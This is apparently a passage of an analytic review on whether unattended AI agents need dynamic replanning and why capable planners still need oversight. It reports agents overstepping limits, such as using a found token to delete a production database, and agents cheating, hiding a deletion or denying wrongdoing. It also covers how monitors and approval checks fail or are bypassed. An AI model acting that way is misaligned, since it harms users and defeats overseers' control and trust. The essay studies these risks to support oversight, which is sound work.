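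| TurboAgent | the planning agent, from steps and conditions in the user's request | the planning agent, and the user through new prompts | the agents, by criteria the user sets | no repair shown, and the analysis leaves out failed simulations |
| HEPTAPOD, to-do mode | the user | the user | the researcher, after automatic checks of the data format | the model reads the error and proposes a correction |
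| HEPTAPOD, planner mode | the agent | the agent, though the user can block its actions | the researcher, after automatic checks of the data format | the model reads the error and proposes a correction |
| HEPTAPOD, explorer mode | the user, one instruction at a time | the user | the user | the model reads the error, and the user decides how to continue |
| Agent-MD | a model proposes it and a researcher approves it | the researcher | a program, by the approved rules | the program pauses, and the model or a researcher reviews the case |

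## Does unsupervised operation require dynamic planning, and is planning enough?

After three failed corrections, AutoMOOSE reports the problem to its user, and Agent-MD pauses until someone has reviewed the case. Both designs assume that a person will eventually read the message. If nobody will, the system apparently has to find its own way forward. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

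1. When a system runs without oversight, nobody steps in if it reaches an unforeseen state.
2. Open-ended work contains unforeseen states.
3. A fixed workflow cannot handle an unforeseen state.
4. So an agent that does open-ended work without oversight must be able to replan.

This argument is that an agent needs to be able to replan to operate without oversight. It doesn't support the further claim that this ability is enough.

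### When nobody can step in

Premise 1 seems to follow from what it means to run without oversight. A program can step in where a person would, as Claude Code's automated check does when it blocks a dangerous action. This can prevent harm in an unforeseen state, but the agent or a person still has to replan if the work is to continue. According to Anthropic's account of building the check, Claude receives the refusal with an instruction to look for a safer path, and after three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the system turns to the user. If the run has no user interface, the program terminates it.

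A person might also step in later. TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*, an opinion piece by Markus Nispel of the network company Extreme Networks, imagines an agent that finds a misconfigured network policy at 2 a.m., confirms that its repair stays within set limits and applies it. A person reviews the changes in the morning. The agent is under oversight if the review comes early enough to undo a bad repair. But if the repair had failed at 2 a.m., nobody would have been there to choose another. Premise 1 therefore holds whenever nobody is available and the work can't wait, which also happens in systems that people oversee well.

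### Which work is open-ended

If "open-ended" only means that nobody can list the possible states in advance, premise 2 is true by definition, and the question is how much work is open-ended in that sense. A good deal of work is not. The customs workflow classifies products without any human decision during the run, and the clay simulations went through 120 cycles with a single review.

Even this work can bring surprises, meaning states that the workflow's author did not foresee. Suppose one case in a thousand does. A report on forty bridges then has about a 4% chance of containing at least one surprise (1 − 0.999⁴⁰), while a customs office that classifies a million products will meet about a thousand. The customs office may still be the better place for an unattended fixed workflow, because its mistakes are cheaper. If a surprise costs €50 in lost duty on average, the expected loss is 5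 cents per product, far less than the cost of having a person look at each one. If a surprise in the bridge report costs €20,000, the expected loss is €20 per bridge, which would pay for a short review of every entry. (All figures are illustrative.) Work is closed enough for an unattended fixed workflow when surprises are so rare or so minor that checking for them would cost more than the losses they cause.

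How closed a task is also depends on what its developers know. Once they have seen an unexpected state, they can write a rule for it, as Wang and colleagues did when they corrected the step count that had stopped one of their simulations. A workflow that needs constant attention in its first month may therefore need hardly any after a year. But new tariffs, software versions and bridges can create states that the rules don't cover, so developers who stop maintaining a workflow can expect unexpected states to reappear.

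### What a fixed workflow can do when its rules run out

A fixed workflow can include a rule to stop, save the work and wait whenever something happens that its author didn't anticipate. This is a serious objection to premise 3, since stopping is often the right response to a situation that nobody understands. But someone then has to resume the work, so the workflow no longer runs end to end.

How much a stop matters depends on how the work is arranged. If 1% of 10,000 independent customs cases stop, the other 9,900 still finish and a person has 100 to review. In a single chain of steps, one stop holds up everything after it, so even a small chance of stopping at each step can leave most long runs unfinished. Stopping can also do harm. A furnace may keep heating a specimen while the software waits, and an overnight network fault can leave customers offline until an engineer responds.

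The rule also works only if the workflow detects that something is wrong. The records of the demolished bridge passed every check in the code, so a catch-all rule would not have applied to them. An agent that can replan has the same problem, as the low recovery rates for silent tool failures show, but it might notice that the records don't make sense.

Another objection is that agents inside a fixed workflow can handle some surprises themselves. The agent that drafts the bridge entry might find a news article about the replacement and write that the inspection records are out of date. The process logic doesn't have to change, because the agent can do this within the drafting step. But asking the contractor for drawings of the new bridge would require a new step, as did the critical Mach number check that was missing from the airfoil run. Premise 3 is therefore true only in the narrower form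 that a fixed workflow cannot finish its work if the situation calls for a step it doesn't contain.

Developers could also keep the fixed workflow for ordinary cases and call a planning agent only when no rule applies. The system would still need some planning, though less of the run would depend on it. But the planner would face mostly unusual cases, so its success rate on ordinary ones would be a poor guide to its performance.

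### Where replanning is necessary

With these corrections, the conclusion applies to only some agents that run without oversight. An agent needs to replan if its work is likely to require steps nobody foresaw and it has to continue before a person can supply them.

| Work | What happens if the rules run out | Does unattended operation require replanning? |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying traded goods | one case waits, or gets a wrong code that an audit can correct | no |
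| Clay simulations | the program pauses and keeps its saved files | no, if the researchers can wait |
| Forty bridge entries due in a month | one entry waits while the others continue | no |
| Redesigning a drone wing overnight | every later step waits | yes, if the client needs the design by morning |
| Repairing a network at night | customers stay offline | yes, for faults that no rule covers |
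| A large software port like Bun's | the agents keep producing the wrong thing | yes |

The claim that agents need dynamic planning before they can run without oversight is reasonable if it is about how useful they can be, but not if it is about safety. A system that reliably stops when it doesn't know what to do can run unattended without harming anyone, provided that stopping is harmless, although it will leave some work unfinished. Dynamic planning can also add risk, because an agent that can leave its workflow has more ways to cause damage.

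### Why a good planner may still need oversight

Planning ability is the ability to work out how to get from the present situation to a goal. An agent can be excellent at this and still fail in ways that call for oversight.

The agent's goal may be wrong. Suppose the town's engineering office mentions that it hopes to report progress, and the agent takes this as its main objective. The agent could then produce an efficient plan for inspecting only the bridges the town has recently repaired. Or the agent may have the right goal but exceed its authority, for instance by closing a bridge to lorries when its job was to recommend a closure.

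An agent may also satisfy a check without serving its purpose. If the workflow rejects inspections more than two years old, the quickest way to finish is to enter a newer date. Some errors may be impossible for anyone at the office to detect, such as a plausible but wrong traffic count for a road where nobody has ever counted traffic. Better planning might help an agent avoid some of these failures, but it might also make the agent better at carrying them out. For example, an agent that mistakenly decides to close a bridge might never work out how to file the order if it plans poorly.

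Letting an agent replan also increases the number of possible action sequences. A person can review a fixed sequence of ten steps in an afternoon. An agent that chooses among five tools at each of ten steps has 5¹⁰ possible sequences, or nearly ten million, and with ten tools it has ten billion. Most will be harmless or pointless, but approving each tool separately doesn't make every combination safe. The office might reasonably let an agent read contractors' confidential bids and publish reports, but the agent could then include a confidential bid in a published report.

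However, developers can let an agent rearrange steps without giving it wider permissions. An agent without access to the bids can replan freely and never leak one. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software around language models, describes autonomy as a setting that developers can adjust for each task and tool. Feng and colleagues want evaluators to measure autonomy separately from capability, which is what current benchmarks mostly measure. A high score on a planning benchmark is no evidence about what an agent will do with an access key it finds.

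### The deletion of PocketOS's database

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a platform for car rental companies. Aquino (2026) describes the incident in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, drawing on an interview with the founder, Jeremy Crane, and on Crane's post about it. The agent, which ran in the coding tool Cursor on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch.

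The agent decided to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It needed an access token, a kind of password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. The token allowed every operation, including deletion. The volume had the same name in the staging and production environments, and Railway's interface did not require confirmation. The deletion erased the production database and its backups within nine seconds. Rental companies lost reservation records and new customer sign-ups. According to the AI Incident Database, Railway later helped recover the data and patched its safeguards.

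This was a kind of replanning, in which the agent met an obstacle, devised a new route, found what the route required and carried it out. The agent went wrong partly by exceeding its authority, since nobody had given it that token for that purpose, and partly by misjudging what the command would delete. Anthropic describes both patterns in its account of its automated check. It calls the first overeager behaviour, in which an agent tries to help but goes further than the user would allow, and it classes misjudging how far an action's effects reach as an honest mistake. One example, adapted from the company's own incident log, is an agent that met a login error and began searching for other access tokens.

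Crane was watching from a computer during the deletion and had set explicit safety rules in the project's configuration, but neither helped. Nine seconds is too short for a person to understand a command and stop it, so Crane's presence gave PocketOS no real oversight. Requiring approval before any deletion would have provided oversight if the person had read the request carefully. A token limited to the staging environment could have prevented the loss without involving anyone.

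The story comes mainly from Crane, who had good reason to emphasise the suppliers' part in it, and a single incident can't show how often such incidents happen. But it is not unique. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both overstepped its task and deceived someone about it. The catalogue doesn't give a rate either, because nobody knows how many runs went well or how many incidents went unreported.

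Capable agents can also cooperate effectively on tasks nobody asked for. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that, during a security evaluation in July, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in a coordinated attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, despite recognising that this was outside their assigned tasks.

### How often agents cheat

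Controlled tests come closer to giving a rate. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, with a benchmark of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Cheating here means tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. The agent would have passed a check of disk space alone, because the deletion freed the space.

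The benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. These are some of the results for the 20 models:

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The differences among the top models are uncertain. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the top and bottom models is too large for such uncertainty to explain, so the choice of model matters a great deal for unattended work. Even the lowest rate isn't negligible for an agent that works all day. If each task carried an independent 0.8% risk, the chance of cheating at least once in a hundred tasks would be 55%. This is not a forecast, because real offices may offer more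 or fewer temptations than Gray Swan's scenarios.

Better planners do not necessarily cheat less. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. According to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, the institute found no relationship between how capable a model was and how readily it cheated, and its researchers blamed training methods. Models often failed to acknowledge that they were cheating, and when users challenged them, fewer than half described it as wrong. An agent's own report is therefore weak protection against cheating.

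The improvement from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 is consistent with developers being able to reduce the tendency through training. Low scores still call for caution, because *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found that models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder ones. This suggests that training suppresses cheating only while an honest solution is within reach, which is worrying for replanning because an agent needs to replan mainly when its first honest attempt has failed. The benchmark also found that simple changes to the environment cut cheating by 5.7 percentage points (a relative reduction of 87.7%), which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%, while agents completed as many tasks as before. Developers can therefore remove many of an agent's opportunities to cheat even if they can't make the agent trustworthy.

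### The case against fully autonomous agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that risk grows with every piece of control that people hand over. The four researchers, who worked at Hugging Face, distinguish five levels according to what the model determines:

| Level | What the model determines | What people still determine |
|---|---|---|
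| Simple processor | nothing about the course of the program | everything |
| Router | which of the existing paths to take | what happens on each path |
| Tool call | which function to run, and with what inputs | what functions do |
| Multi-step agent | what to do next and whether to continue | which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | what new code to write and run | nothing |

At the first four levels, developers control the code the agent can use, so they can, for example, block all communication with outsiders. At the fifth level, the agent can write new code to communicate. Human guardrails cover only what people thought of, and the agent can keep creating processes outside them. This is the best argument in the paper, and it applies premise 2 to safety. If nobody can foresee every state the work will reach, nobody can write a safety rule for each one. Developers can therefore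 rely less on a list of forbidden actions as the agent needs to replan more.

Mitchell and colleagues also point out that steps which look safe individually may combine into something harmful, and that people are especially likely to place undeserved trust in a system that is mostly correct. They give an example from 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found that the alarm was false.

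Their position is less sweeping than the title suggests. They favour semi-autonomous systems with reliable overrides, clear boundaries and tests to confirm that the agent can't bypass them. They don't ask for human approval of every action. Their only reply to people who hope that artificial general intelligence will help with problems such as climate change and hunger is that humans should keep some control over it.

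The paper is inconsistent about where full autonomy begins. It defines full autonomy in one place as the ability to write and run code "beyond predefined constraints", but its table of levels mentions only writing and running code. Claude Code is therefore fully autonomous under the table whenever it runs a script it has just written, even if an engineer has read every line, but not under the definition if something outside the agent enforces limits on the script. The definition is the better guide, because the argument is about what the agent can do in situations its developers didn't foresee.

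The evidence is also indirect. Mitchell and colleagues collected claims about agents from product descriptions, surveys, case studies and news reports, and worked out how higher levels of autonomy would affect each of 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. They didn't measure how often agents cause harm at each level. They found "no clear benefit" in full autonomy, although they also found in their analysis that assistance, efficiency and relevance can improve as autonomy increases. They could reply that semi-autonomous systems already offer most of these benefits. That is plausible when a person can answer within minutes, but harder to defend for the network fault at 2 a.m.

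The missile alarm supports a narrower lesson than the one drawn from it. People caught the error because they could compare several independent warning systems. Someone who approves a command after glancing at its text usually has nothing to compare it with.

### Whether automated checks can replace approval

Critics of step-by-step human approval can accept much of this and still argue that it is the wrong safeguard. Approval is slow, and the experiment with 1,053 testers showed that people get worse at it the more often they do it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) regards human involvement as important where mistakes could do serious harm, such as in healthcare and policing, but says it is often impractical because decisions come too fast. The report also warns that people tend to trust automated systems too much.

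Prompts can drive people to give up review. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of trouble with agents and computer files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without prompts, which the study attributes to the burden of answering hundreds per session. In 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt did not show what the command would do. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine but does not show what the script contains.

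*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats this as a problem of allocating limited attention. Its models suggest that asking a person about every action can be less safe than asking about fewer. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a reviewer who sees every action gets so tired that they catch only 10% of the dangerous ones. If a filter instead forwards only suspicious actions, including 80% of the dangerous ones, and the rested reviewer catches 60% of those, the total caught is 48%. A filter that forwarded only 5% of the dangerous actions would do worse than the tired reviewer, because even a fully alert person could catch no more than that 5%. The paper's results come from modelling, not experiments with people, but the mechanism is consistent with the fatigue seen in Anthropic's test.

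Industry has been moving towards such filters. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites Microsoft's advice to a US government consultation that systems should refer only high-impact or uncertain actions to people. It also cites a prediction in work by Google DeepMind that attackers will exploit reviewers by tiring them out or showing them harmless-looking summaries. An automated filter would at least resist the first tactic, because it doesn't tire.

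Anthropic describes cases in which its automated check stopped improvisation like that which harmed PocketOS. In one, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. The check blocked this and prompted the user for a decision. In another, Claude tried to shut down processes across about two thousand groups of running programs, which would have destroyed training jobs in progress. The outside firm Apollo Research attacked the check with synthetic examples, and after improvements the share that got through fell from 12% to 7%. Teams that use the check also submit about 25% more code changes, although keener users may have adopted it first.

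One of Anthropic's results is less informative about the check. In a test by another firm, Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack Claude through malicious instructions succeeded while the check was on. But with all permission checks off, only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models. The models resisted nearly all of the attacks by themselves, so the check had very little left to catch.

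Standing rules are another alternative to constant approval. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants decided in advance which kinds of action an agent could always take, never take or take only after asking. These rules blocked less overreach than approval of each action did. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, 15 ran automatically and users approved the other 133 when the agent asked. For access to private data, 23 of 35 participants chose "ask", although "never" would have stopped all of the overreach without blocking anything the task required. The trial is therefore stronger evidence against letting users set the rules than against rules themselves.

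An automated check that reviews single actions won't detect that the agent has dropped ten site visits from its plan, or that every step serves the wrong goal. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let one system monitor another are weakening, so supervising agents may also get harder. Developers often have the monitor read the agent's reasoning as well as its actions. Anthropic's check deliberately excludes the reasoning so that the agent can't talk the check into a bad decision. This also protects the check if the reasoning becomes less reliable, but leaves it with less evidence of what the agent is trying to do.

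In Anthropic's earlier test, the check missed 17% of real overeager actions. In most of the misses that the company examined, the check had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. A request to "clean up" a proposed code change, for example, is not permission to overwrite the project's history. Automated checks can probably take over most routine approvals, since few people read those carefully. They are much less dependable when the user has never made clear what the agent is allowed to do.
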